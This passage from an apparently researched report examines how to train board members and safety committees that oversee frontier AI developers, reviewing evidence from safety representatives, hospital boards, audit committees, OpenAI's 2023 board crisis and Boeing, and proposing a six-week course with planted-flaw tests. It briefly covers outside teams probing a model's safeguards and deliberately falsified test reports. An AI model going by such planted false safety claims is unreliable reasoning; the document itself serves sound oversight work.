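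People can also trust themselves too much. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. A short course that made a trustee feel like an expert could likewise lead her to reject good advice from a person or an AI.

Some researchers have begun to test whether seeing an AI's output can help people judge how sure to be. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) compared three groups of 100 people, who did a classification task before and after seeing an AI's output. One group saw probabilities from an AI that was too cautious, another saw corrected probabilities from the same AI, and the third saw only its yes-or-no answers. As the title indicates, the badly calibrated AI improved people's calibration, perhaps because its caution offset their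 overconfidence. If so, the most accurate model is not always the best one for training people, and a model that gives too high a probability that a developer's safeguards work might do harm.

Participants in these experiments worked alone on short tasks and had no company to supervise. A committee has more time and can question the people who wrote the report, but it faces managers who want a particular answer.

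### Practice, feedback and refreshers

The courses that worked made people use what they had learned. Pakistani officials wrote about applying econometrics to their own jobs, Steib's students solved a realistic case and received feedback on their answer, and the forecasters could compare each prediction with what happened. But these experiments compared whole courses with no course or a placebo, so they can't separate the effects of practice, feedback and realistic material.

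Reviews of worker safety training offer some evidence on methods. Michael Burke and colleagues (2006), in *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods*, combined 95 studies with nearly 21,000 participants. They found that workers learned more from courses that involved them more actively, ranked from lectures and videos up to hands-on practice. But they were mostly comparing different studies, so some of the difference may come from the workers or their jobs. Lynda Robson and colleagues (2012) used a stricter standard and reviewed 22 randomised trials. They found strong evidence that training changes how safely workers behave, but not enough evidence to say whether it reduces injuries and illness.

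Most of these workers were learning to protect themselves from hazards they met every day. A worker who learns to put on a respirator correctly can use that skill the next morning. An overseer learns a different kind of skill, such as noticing that a safety case has left out a threat, and may wait months for a report that requires it. The more active methods probably suit overseers too, but the size of the benefit could be quite different.

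The delay matters because skills can fade quickly. Training in natural frequencies without a diagram lost more than two-thirds of its advantage in eight weeks, and the medical reviewers' advantage was no longer clear after six months. The Pakistani officials' habits lasted at least a year, perhaps because they had learned a general preference for one kind of evidence rather than a technique with steps to remember. A yearly refresher, like the one for Australian safety representatives, would therefore come too late for some of the skills an overseer needs. A short exercise just before each major decision would fit the evidence better, though nobody seems to have tested that schedule on a board.

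Confidence may not fade at the same rate. Suppose that before a course a trustee finds two of nine planted errors in a report and believes she has found three. Afterwards she finds three and believes she has found six. She reads better, but she now overestimates herself by three errors instead of one, and may approve a report she would once have sent to an adviser. Her extra confidence would look like a success in a satisfaction survey. To detect the problem, a teacher has to ask her, before showing her the answers, how many errors she thinks she has missed.

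## Whether trained overseers oversee better

A course for overseers is worth its cost only if they ask better questions afterwards and the organisation makes better decisions as a result. The evidence on this is weaker than the evidence on learning. Researchers can hand out books to civil servants by lottery, but they can rarely choose which hospitals or banks get trained directors. They usually have to compare organisations that trained their overseers with those that didn't, and because well-run organisations train more, any difference between the two groups may not be due to the training.

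Useless training can look valuable simply because well-run hospitals are more likely to train their boards. Suppose 60 of 100 well-run hospitals train their boards, and 20 of 100 badly run ones do. Good care is given at 80% of the well-run hospitals and 40% of the badly run ones, whether or not their boards are trained. Among the 80 hospitals with trained boards, 56 give good care, or 70%. Among the other 120, 64 do, or 53%. A survey would find a gap of 17 percentage points, all of it due to how well the hospitals were run.

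### What safety representatives do after a course

In 2001, David Walters and colleagues at South Bank University surveyed British safety representatives for the Health and Safety Executive about what they had done after union courses. According to The Irish Times' *Training key to employee health and safety activity*, the researchers picked 5,800 representatives from the TUC's records, received about 1,400 completed questionnaires and carried out 133 interviews. After training, 63% of representatives said they had tackled hazards, for example by stopping the use of a dangerous substance or getting a ventilation system repaired, and 57% said they had influenced their employer.

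Only about a quarter of the representatives replied, and the most active ones may have been the most likely to reply. The true share who had tackled a hazard could be anywhere from about 15%, if none of the non-respondents had, to about 91%, if all of them had. There was also no untrained group for comparison, and new representatives would probably tackle some hazards in their first year without any course.

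Hazards' *Union safety rep training* (2004) gives more results from the same research. After the advanced ten-day course, 89% of representatives started health and safety initiatives at work. After the introductory course, 65% said they were doing as much as before or more, but this combined figure doesn't show how many were doing more. The 89% may partly reflect who signs up for the advanced course, since representatives who had lost interest would probably not take it.

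Training seems to change how safety representatives talk with colleagues more than how they talk with senior managers. Personnel Today's *Union safety representatives prove invaluable* describes a study of training on back injuries by the Health and Safety Executive and the union Unite. After the training, nearly six in ten representatives raised back problems more often with colleagues, but fewer than three in ten raised them more often with senior managers. Overseers of AI developers work mostly with senior managers, so the lower figure is the better guide to what a course might change.

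A later evaluation had a stronger design. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) commissioned the Institute for Employment Studies (IES) to assess HSE's courses for representatives, some of which managers also attended. The researchers studied 12 organisations, interviewed participants and their managers in three waves, and ran a two-wave survey, according to IES's *Worker involvement*. Asking managers gives some check on what representatives claim, and asking repeatedly shows whether a change lasts. The final report, published by HSE, found lasting improvements in representatives' confidence, their work with managers and the way their organisations assessed risks. But employers who send managers on a course about involving workers presumably want to involve them already.

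Ontario's compulsory certification for joint health and safety committee (JHSC) members, with its common syllabus and exam, would suit a large study of what members do after training. *Evaluating the effectiveness of distance learning in delivering Ontario's JHSC certification training* instead describes an Institute for Work & Health project that compared classroom and online courses by testing members' knowledge before and after Part One of the training. The Workers Health & Safety Centre, which sells such training, objected that the project did not check whether members later remembered the material or used it at work. The project also covered only three of more than 50 approved providers.

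*Survey on the implementation of the Occupational Health and Safety Act* (Foromo, Chabeli and Satekge, 2016) questioned 127 senior nurses and nursing managers at a Johannesburg hospital about its health and safety representatives. Three-quarters said the hospital's chief executive had appointed the representatives by signed letter. But 52% said the representatives rarely or never had training for the role, and 64% said the representatives rarely or never carried out their tasks.

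The two percentages don't show that the representatives did little because nobody had trained them. If everyone answered both questions, 66 people reported a lack of training, 81 reported neglected tasks, and anywhere from 20 to 66 could have reported both. At 66, every respondent who saw no training also saw neglect, but at 20, neglect was more common where people reported training. The hospital was also failing in many other ways, most of which a course for the representatives would not have changed. In the same survey, 76% said that their ward rarely or never had a written safety policy, and 90% said that the safety committee never investigated incidents.

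### Fewer injuries?

The best-known British evidence that safety committees reduce injuries came from Barry Reilly and colleagues in 1995. Their analysis of a national workplace survey found lower injury rates in factories where workers had a say in safety, especially through unions. Walters, Nichols and colleagues (2005) repeated the analysis in *The role and effectiveness of safety representatives in influencing workplace health* and could not get reliable results. With more than 40 variables and only about 430 workplaces, the model's estimates were extremely sensitive.

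Walters and colleagues also analysed a survey from 1998. They first used a Poisson regression, which assumes that injury counts vary only about as much as chance would make them. In this model, joint safety arrangements were linked to fewer injuries, with a p-value of about 0.04. But real injury counts vary much more than that, because some workplaces are far more dangerous than others. With a model that allows for this extra variation, the p-value rose to about 0.12, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The estimate still pointed towards fewer injuries, so the result doesn't show that the arrangements were useless.

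Bias could run in either direction. A careful employer may both welcome representatives and prevent accidents, which would make representatives look more effective than they are. But workers in dangerous industries have more reason to organise, so representatives may be concentrated where injuries are common, which would hide a real benefit.

Walters and colleagues had the same difficulty in their case studies of five sites in the chemicals industry. The sites with systematic safety management also had the best-developed worker representation and better accident records, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the representatives from the effect of the management. Their overall conclusion was only that employers should not leave safety to management alone.

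### Employee directors without the votes

Employees who sit on company boards rarely change big decisions. The best evidence comes from changes in the law, which reduce the bias from well-run companies choosing differently about whether to have employee directors. In 1994, for example, Germany stopped requiring small, newly formed stock corporations to have employee directors, so researchers could compare these companies with older ones that were still required to have them. *Codetermination and Power in the Workplace* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviewed such studies from several countries and found that giving workers a minority of board seats had no effect on wages and zero or small positive effects on productivity and profit.

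These studies measure the effect of having a seat on the board and don't isolate the effect of training. But training won't help a director who has no way to affect a decision. Shareholders' representatives can nearly always outvote employee directors. In a version of the review published by the Economic Policy Institute, fewer than 5% of Finnish representatives reported any influence over strategic decisions. One said management had already decided what to do by the time he heard about it. In Sweden, by contrast, over 90% of directors thought employee directors had a large effect on decisions about working conditions. That suggests these representatives had influence where they knew the subject and shareholders were willing to give way.

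Conchon and Waddington (2015) similarly concluded, from a survey of employee directors in 16 European countries, that a board seat brings real power only under certain conditions. In the University of Manchester's *The UK policy challenges implicit in board-level employee representation*, Conchon warned that a system that lets representatives watch decisions without affecting them will fall into disrepute. *What is Board-level Employee Representation?*, from ETUI, the research institute of Europe's trade unions, lists poor training among the problems, along with minority status, confidentiality rules that stop representatives from using what they learn, and the risk that management wins them over. A course could address the poor training, and perhaps the risk of being won over.

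### Hospital boards

Hospital boards resemble AI safety committees in that lay members have to judge the quality of technical work by professionals. In *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care* (2010), Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein surveyed the board chairs of about 1,000 nonprofit American hospitals. Fewer than half of the boards put quality of care among their top two priorities, and only a minority had received training in it. Boards of hospitals with good quality scores did much more to oversee quality than those with poor scores.

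The training may have helped, but a hospital that takes quality seriously would train its board, discuss quality at meetings and hire good clinical managers, and the effects of these can't be separated using the survey. For a course designer, the most useful finding is probably that none of the chairs at hospitals with poor scores thought their hospital performed worse than a typical American hospital, and 58% thought it performed better. A chair who believes this has no reason to ask for training or to question a reassuring report. Showing chairs how their hospital's results compare with others might do more good than a general course.

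In *Explaining organisational responses to a board-level quality improvement intervention* (2019), Lorelei Jones and colleagues followed six hospital organisations for 30 months while their boards took part in an English programme to improve how they oversaw quality. The researchers conducted 54 interviews with board members and observed meetings. Two organisations changed their processes as the programme intended, and a third adapted it with good results. Two others, where the programme had little connection with the board's normal work, dropped out when it competed with other initiatives. The sixth used it to reinforce its existing focus on satisfying the regulator.

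The difference between them was whether the board already functioned and whether it had spare capacity, which participants called "space to think" and "someone to do the doing". With only six organisations, other differences could have mattered too. But the result fits a wider problem, which is that boards under pressure have the least time to use the help they most need. A study that compares boards that finished a course with boards that gave up would therefore overstate the course's benefit.

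### Financial experts

There is more research on company accounts, though it covers people who gained their expertise through their careers, not through a course for directors. *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements* (Lawrence Abbott, Susan Parker and Gary Peters, 2004) compared 88 companies that had to correct their annual accounts with similar companies that did not. Companies with a financial expert on the audit committee were less likely to have made a correction.

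An expert may have caught errors before publication. Careful companies may also have recruited experts, or experts may have turned down seats at companies with suspicious accounts. Corrections are also a flawed measure, because a company corrects its accounts only after someone finds a mistake. A poor committee could have a clean record if nobody looked. Counts of safety incidents at AI developers have the same flaw, since a developer with better monitoring may report more of them.

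Investors seem to value narrow expertise. *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* (Mark DeFond, Rebecca Hann and Xuesong Hu, 2005) examined share prices around 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees. Prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert, but not when the member had broader financial experience. The gain appeared mainly at companies whose governance was already strong. Investors apparently thought that one knowledgeable person could do little for a weak board, though share prices reflect only their expectations, which can be wrong.

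Expertise can also come with more risk-taking. Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson studied American banks in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014). Before the financial crisis, banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk and performed slightly better. During the crisis they performed much worse.

Minton and colleagues tested whether reckless chief executives had chosen experts who would approve their plans, and did not find that they had. They think the experts supported the extra risk because it looked good for shareholders at the time. Banks with complicated, risky businesses may also have needed more experts, so the study doesn't prove that expertise caused the risk. But it does count against the assumption that a director who understands a danger will vote to reduce it. She may decide that the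 risk is worth taking, particularly when other people would bear much of the loss.

### The claim about AI-savvy boards

In 2025 Peter Weill and colleagues at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research reported that companies with "digitally and AI-savvy" boards outperformed their peers by 10.9 percentage points in return on equity. Companies without such boards were 3.8 points below their industry's average. Consultants widely cite these numbers as a reason for boards to learn about AI.

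Return on equity is profit divided by the shareholders' stake in the company. It can rise even if the business doesn't improve. A company that earns $10 million on equity of $100 million has a return of 10%. Ignoring tax, if it borrows $50 million at 5% interest to buy back its own shares, profit falls to $7.5 million and equity to $50 million, so the return rises to 15%. Financial choices like this could account for some of the gap between companies, whatever their directors know about AI.

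Causation could also run the other way, because profitable, fast-growing companies find it easier to attract directors with technology careers, and companies that already use technology well are more likely to want them. Comparing each company with its industry removes some of this effect, but good and bad companies in the same industry would still differ.

Even if savvy boards do raise profits, that is little evidence that they improve safety, since a board that understood AI could earn more by approving products sooner. The 10.9 points measure profit, so they are not a sound basis for deciding how to train an AI developer's safety committee.

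### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI's board had technical knowledge when it fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. The four directors who removed him included Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a leading machine learning researcher, and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. The board's complaint was about information. It announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

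Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. She said this made it almost impossible to know how well those processes worked. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, replied that an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products did not lead to the dismissal. That finding about the board's motives does not settle whether the directors had accurate information.

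If Toner is right, a course on reading safety reports would have been little use to her, because she never received the material to examine. But it could have helped directors notice that something was missing. A director who knows that developers normally test models for dangerous abilities before release can ask for the results, even if nobody has mentioned a release.

The directors also had less power in practice than the company's legal documents gave them. They dismissed Altman, the chief executive, as the documents allowed. Three days later, about 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to resign and join Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless Altman returned and the board stepped down. They also called the directors incapable of overseeing the company. Within a week of the dismissal, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and only one of the four directors who had removed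 him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

The directors might have changed this outcome if they had rehearsed how to explain such a decision to staff and investors, gathered their evidence in a form they could publish, and asked beforehand what employees would do. More knowledge of machine learning would not have changed it. Overseers can learn to prepare in these ways, but few courses about AI would teach them how.

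### Boeing before the 737 MAX accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing's board included people who knew the industry well, such as Lawrence Kellner, who had run Continental Airlines, and David Calhoun, who had led General Electric's aircraft engine business.

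Shareholders sued the directors, and in 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main part of the case to proceed. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss safety at its meetings, and had no process requiring managers to report safety problems to it. The court had to accept these allegations as true at that stage. The directors then settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, so the case never went to trial.

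Toner says that her board at OpenAI received wrong answers. If the complaint is accurate, Boeing's directors had not set up a regular way of asking questions, and experience of running an airline evidently did not prompt them to create one. A lesson on the BP refinery explosion at Texas City might have done so, since the main point of that case is that directors need separate information about major hazards.

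Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety in 2019, and the settlement required Boeing to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require a similar safety committee at AI startups. Such a committee puts safety on the board's agenda, but it can still miss a serious problem. In January 2024, more than four years after Boeing created its committee, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing.

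### When training can matter

Training is likely to improve oversight only when overseers also have access to information, time to study it, authority to act on it, and enough independence to be willing to act. Most of the evidence for these conditions comes from cases where one of them was missing, so it shows what makes training useless more clearly than it shows how much training helps.

Access has to include the right to investigate without waiting for managers to mention things. The 2001 research on British representatives attributed their effectiveness to training, opportunities to investigate and a regular channel to management. At an AI developer, that could mean a fixed schedule of reports and private meetings with the staff who run the safety tests. Managers are poor judges of their own openness. In a survey cited by Walters and colleagues, 93% of employers thought they consulted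 workers directly about safety, but only 53% of employees agreed.

The British representatives often complained that they lacked time, and lack of time stopped some of the English hospital boards from using their programme at all. A trustee who reads a 200-page risk report at three minutes a page needs ten hours to read it once. If she receives it two days before a meeting and has a full-time job, she will probably read only the summary, and her training will help her only with what management chose to put in it.

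Overseers' authority depends on when they can act as well as on what the charter allows. Walters and colleagues describe a "side-car effect" in Scandinavia, where companies set up elaborate safety committees alongside the managers who controlled production. The committees dealt with problems after those managers had made the decisions that caused them. A developer's safety committee could end up in the same position if it sees a model only after the company has announced a launch date. Overseers also need some support from staff, or at least a plan for doing without it, as OpenAI's experience in 2023 showed.

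Independence requires more than not working for the company. The bank directors whom Minton and colleagues studied were formally independent but still favoured risks that later hurt their banks. Training will make an overseer better at pursuing whatever goal she has, so a charter should state whose safety she is there to protect, and her pay should not rise when the company releases models faster.

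The probabilities of these conditions multiply. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a serious flaw appears in the documents an overseer receives, and a 50% chance that the company acts on her objection if she makes one. Suppose also that training raises her chance of noticing the flaw from two in nine to three in nine, as it did for errors in the medical reviewers' experiment. Training then raises her chance of getting the flaw fixed from about 5.6% to 8.3%. Full access to the documents, without training, would raise it from 5.6% to 11.1%. With full access, the same training would add 5.6 percentage points instead of 2.8, but it would add nothing if the flaw never appeared in anything she received.

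Training can also improve the other conditions, which the calculation leaves out. Representatives in the British survey found that courses helped them obtain information, and Walters and colleagues think it quite likely that active representatives make managers more willing to work with them. But they also found that representatives struggle to achieve much where managers are neither willing nor able to respond. An overseer who has learned which test results to request can at least find out early whether she is dealing with such managers.

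## Current courses, and a programme for overseers of AI developers

A new member of a developer's safety committee can easily find a course on AI for directors, but these courses tend to prepare people to oversee companies that use AI, such as a bank that buys fraud-detection software. Someone who oversees a company that builds frontier models needs practice with different documents and decisions, and the developer or the committee would have to arrange most of this practice.

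### What a new member can take today

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) runs one of the fuller courses, the *Effective AI Oversight for Directors Certificate Program*, with Carnegie Mellon University. It takes 22 hours online, and directors have up to six months to finish. It costs from $3,995 for corporate members to $4,995 for non-members, including two attempts at a final exam. The course opens with an overview and closes with a synthesis. The eight modules in between cover data management, digital strategy, data-driven decisions, the basics of AI, infrastructure, the role of the company's data and AI leader, responsible governance, and security.

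This course would suit a director of an insurer who wants to know whether its claims software is reliable. A member of a developer's committee would probably learn something from the modules on basics and security, but the syllabus has no module on testing a model for dangerous abilities or judging a safety case. Passing the exam shows that a director has learned the course material, but not that she can find a fault in a report that management wants her to accept.

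NACD also sells a two-hour workshop for whole boards. According to NACD's *AI Strategy and Governance*, the completion certificate goes to the board as a whole, so it would presumably also cover a director who joined later and never attended. Other sessions listed in NACD's *Education & Events* teach directors to use generative AI tools themselves.

Business schools offer similar courses. One from UNSW, an Australian university, takes two days in person and costs $3,950. The university counts it as 18 hours of learning, including preparation. Directors learn to govern innovation, assess whether their organisation is ready for AI, and manage risk and compliance. INSEAD, which has an international programme for directors, presented its *AI for Boards* course at an online session in May 2026.

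EqualAI, a nonprofit that promotes AI governance, offers the Badge Program, a certification for executives from any industry. EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* notes that a board's role depends on whether the company builds AI models as a core business or only uses them, but its examples of AI use are mostly tasks such as screening job applicants and answering customers.

The advice behind such courses can mislead an overseer of a developer. *How to Build the Board's AI Competency* (Box, 2024) lists six things directors need, from a basic understanding of machine learning to business judgement and continuous learning, but the list does not include reading safety evidence. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025) warns directors to be suspicious when managers describe AI projects in technical terms without clear business outcomes. That is sensible advice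 for a retailer, but a developer's safety committee needs the technical terms, because a manager who describes a model's launch only by its business outcomes leaves out the safety evidence the committee is there to judge.

Sandlin and colleagues describe one method worth copying. A company that required its directors to train had independent experts lead them through a simulated crisis in which the company was sued over discrimination by its AI. The directors had to identify the risks and decide how to respond, and the exercise exposed gaps in the company's procedures. A developer could use the same method with a disputed release instead of a lawsuit.

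### How many boards have trained

Few boards seem to have organised AI training for their members. EqualAI reports that only 18% of directors in a 2025 NACD survey said they had an established AI education plan, though this figure is second-hand and may not be exact. EqualAI also reports that 23% of boards had checked where their company uses AI, while Sandlin and colleagues give 21%, from a question that 211 directors answered. The figures may come from different versions of the survey.

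In Asia, Tech Edition's *Asia’s boards place AI and digital transformation at the top* reported that 31% of organisations surveyed required directors to take AI training, and 28% had appointed board members with AI expertise. These figures cover plans and requirements. They don't show how many directors took a course, since some will have skipped a required one and others will have paid for one themselves.

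Many directors say they need to learn more about AI. *Governance of AI* (Marks, Abrash and Probst, 2025) reports a Deloitte survey in which 66% of respondents said their boards knew too little about AI. For 31%, AI was not on the board's agenda, down from 45% in the previous survey. In PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation*, 71% of directors said AI was the board capability that most needed strengthening. Both firms sell advice on AI, so they benefit from findings like these.

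BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), a survey of 625 leaders, found that boards were confident they understood AI, while chief executives were less sure that the boards did. The boards may overrate themselves, or the chief executives may underrate boards whose questions they dislike. Testing what directors can do might show which is true, but more opinion surveys won't.

### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

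Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has required companies to address their people's knowledge of AI. The duty applies to providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them at work. It also covers American developers that sell in the EU. Article 4 originally required these companies to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy.

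The EU relaxed this duty in 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this a "binding obligation of means". Lawmakers explained that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and particularly burdened smaller ones. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July.

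Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of AI literacy, which would fit much of an overseer's work. The definition includes the knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and an awareness of its risks and possible harms. But Article 4 of the Act covers only a company's employees and other people who operate or use AI systems on its behalf.

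Guidance on the earlier version, which used the same words, does not settle whether that includes directors. The European Commission's *AI Literacy* takes the words to cover anyone in the organisation who deals directly with an AI system, as well as outsiders such as contractors. *Compulsory or optional?*, by the law firm CMS, includes executives and managing directors because they make strategic decisions about AI. Neither mentions independent directors.

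Article 4 probably doesn't cover an independent director who only reads reports about a model, because she does not operate or use the model for the company. It arguably does cover her if she asks the company's model to summarise a risk report, but the company could then meet its duty by teaching her to use the model safely, without teaching her to judge the report. Article 4 is even less likely to cover an Anthropic trustee, because she supervises the company through a separate body.

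Compliance is also easy. *AI literacy*, from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that companies need no standard course or outside certificate. It recommends keeping records and offering refresher training as systems change, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. National authorities enforce Article 4. The Commission said they could impose penalties under national law, although CMS had read the article as an appeal with no penalty. A developer that wants trained overseers will therefore have to write the requirement into its own charter.

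### A programme of 30 hours

The proposed programme below combines designs from other fields with the evidence on what people learn and remember. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the hours are estimates. It takes six weeks, which would fit between the accord's December 2026 timetable and the first committee reviews planned for the end of January.

| Week | Module | Hours | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
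| 1 | First planted-flaw test; powers, papers and deadlines | 4 | An independent teacher; the committee's lawyer; a serving member |
| 2 | Reading test results | 6 | A university statistician |
| 3 | Reading risk reports and safety cases | 6 | An external evaluator, using another evaluator's report |
| 4 | The company's models, safeguards and incidents | 5 | The developer's safety staff, with the independent teacher present |
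| 5 | Getting answers from managers | 3 | An overseer from another field, or a union trainer |
| 6 | Rehearsed release decision; second planted-flaw test | 6 | The independent teacher |

Before any lessons, each member takes a planted-flaw test, which scores her on how many deliberate errors she finds in a document and gives her a baseline. She spends the rest of the first week learning which decisions she can delay, how long she has to do so, and which documents management must send her first. This comes before the statistics because a release could come to her for a vote in her second week. If it does, she should vote with an adviser beside her, because suspending her vote until she finished the course would give managers a reason to launch early.

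The second week has six one-hour sessions, each on one check: the number of attempts, a record with no failures, what counts as a success, the software around the model, how hard the testers tried, and false alarms. Every session ends with a slide that omits a number the member needs, because slides in real meetings often omit such numbers. In the third week, the group examines one public risk report claim by claim, and each member then does the same alone with a shorter report.

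Only the fourth week requires confidential company information. Safety staff take members through one real incident, from the first alarm to the repair, and explain how they know the repair worked. In the fifth week, members practise with actors who play managers. One manager promises to deliver a missing report "after launch", and another answers a simple question with jargon. Members also draft the message they would send to staff if they delayed a popular model. A draft like this could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023.

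A lay overseer who wants more background can also take a public course on AI safety. The course would be a poor substitute for the programme's third and fourth weeks, because she has to judge the documents of the company she oversees.

### Rehearsing a release

The rehearsal uses the real system card, risk report, managers' recommendation and any evaluator's report from an earlier release, with the outcome removed. Members get these papers two days before the meeting. They spend two hours reading and three in the meeting, where the developer's managers argue for a launch date.

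Each member first writes down her concerns, her provisional decision and the probability that a serious problem will appear within three months. The expert member speaks last. The committee must then decide whether to release, restrict or delay the model, and write down what evidence would change its decision. For example, it might require an outside team to spend two weeks trying to get past the safeguards and report directly to the committee, since "improve the safeguards" would be too vague.

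The teacher leaves out one document the committee would normally receive and sees whether anyone asks for it. She also includes one technical question that no member can answer, to see whether the committee asks for an adviser before it votes. Afterwards, she reveals what happened to the model.

Famous releases make poor cases because members will remember how they ended. A lesser-known model is better, or an internal version that the company never launched. The cases should also include releases that went well. If every case ends in disaster, members may learn to delay everything, and managers will stop taking their objections seriously. The teacher should grade the questions members asked and the reasons they gave, because a careless committee can reach the right decision by luck.

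Before each major new model, members take a three-hour refresher. They spend the first hour on a short report with planted flaws, and the second on what has changed in the company's tests and thresholds since the last release. In the third hour, before they see any results, they agree how many attempts at each test will count and which results would make them ask for a delay. They also compare their predictions from the last release with what happened.

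### The planted-flaw test

The independent teacher starts with an old risk report of about fifteen pages and plants ten errors in it. She might delete the number of trials, change "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely", or compare two models that ran on different software. She might also present a model's account of its own behaviour as outside evidence, or use a threshold that differs from the one in the previous report. Each error should be serious enough that a careful committee would want it corrected before a vote.

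She needs two versions of the test, because members would remember questions from the first test when they took the second. Half the group takes version A before the course and version B after it, and the other half does the reverse. If version B is easier, the difference then affects the scores from before and after the course equally. Whoever marks the answers should not know which ones came after the course.

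The marker also counts false alarms, because a member could find all ten errors by underlining every sentence. Real reports also have weaknesses of their own, and a member who finds one the teacher overlooked should get credit. Before seeing the answers, each member estimates how many errors she missed, to show whether the course has made her overconfident.

The test measures only reading, so a member who passes may still say nothing in the meeting. The rehearsal can partly fill this gap if the teacher also plants two or three flaws in those papers and an observer notes who found each one on paper and who raised it in front of the managers.

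### How many people the test needs

Suppose untrained people find a typical flaw 40% of the time, and trained people find it 60% of the time. That would be a large improvement, but it is hard to detect in a small group. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If each person judges a single flaw, the number of people needed in each group is:

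n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit, the 0.84 comes from the 80% target, and 0.5 is the average of the two success rates. The numerator is about 3.87 and the denominator is 0.04, so n is about 96.8. The study therefore needs 97 trained people and 97 untrained ones, far more than any safety committee has.

Testing each person on ten flaws produces more data. Ten people in each group would be enough if all the answers were independent, but they are not, because careful readers tend to find more flaws than hurried ones. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of judgements needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flaws per person and ρ (rho) is how strongly one person's answers resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

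With ten flaws and a ρ of 0.2, which is a guess, the correction is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. The study then needs about 272 judgements, and so 28 people, in each group. Doubling the test to 20 flaws would reduce this only to 24 people, and no test length would bring it below 20.

Two groups of 28 would require 56 people, but if all six signatories of the White House accord had committees of five, there would be only 30 members in total. Committees would therefore have to pool their results over several years. Even that may not be enough, because members of the same committee learn together and pick up the same habits. The teacher should also vary the flaws between groups. Otherwise, a good result might only mean that the course had covered those ten flaws.

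A faster way is to try the course on stand-ins, such as retired judges, officers and company directors who do not oversee an AI developer. An independent institute could recruit 60 of them and choose by lottery who takes the course first. The others would take both tests before getting the course. Using stand-ins also avoids having real overseers vote on a release untrained for the sake of an experiment.

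A single committee should be careful about reading improvement into its own scores. If a member goes from finding four flaws in ten to finding six, luck alone would produce a gap at least that wide about half the time. The members' answers are more useful for finding shared blind spots. If none of five members noticed that a threshold had moved, the committee should practise checking for this or ask an adviser to check every time.

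### Cost, secrets and certificates

The largest burden is probably on committee members' time. A committee of five would spend 150 hours on the programme and 15 on each refresher. Five places on NACD's course at the non-member rate would cost just under $25,000. Even a tailored programme at ten times that price would cost about $250,000, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. The developer's safety staff are harder to spare than the money, especially just before a release, so they should teach only what nobody else can.

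Half of the 30 hours, those in weeks two, three and five, need no confidential material. Several companies' overseers could take those modules together, using published system cards and risk reports, which would spread the cost and make it easier to pool test scores. Each company would run the other modules separately, in a room where it controls the documents. The outside teacher would have to sign a confidentiality agreement, but the agreement should let her tell the committee anything she learns, including that the staff left something out of their lesson.

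A test report with planted errors contains false statements about a real model's safety, so every page should carry a warning in case it leaks. Managers should not see individual scores, because they could learn which kinds of flaw each member is likely to miss. Directors may also worry that a poor score could be used against them in a lawsuit. The independent teacher could give each member her own result and the committee only the combined figures.

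A certificate would be the easiest part of the programme to publicise and the least informative. Once a company can announce that its whole committee is certified, managers have a reason to prefer an easy exam, and members who have passed have less reason to admit that they don't understand something. The pressure would be stronger if the companies ran the certifying body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes reported plans for an industry body, without government oversight, that would set standards for certifying outside auditors. If that body also approved courses for overseers, developers would be deciding what their own supervisors learn, the kind of arrangement Sandlin and colleagues call "circular governance".

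The committee could publish who taught each module, who chose the teachers, and how many members completed the refresher before each release. It could also report the share of planted flaws that members found in tests, combined with other committees' results so that nobody can identify members who scored poorly. An independent institute should set the tests and keep them secret until everyone has taken them, because a committee that wrote its own test could raise its score by planting easier flaws.
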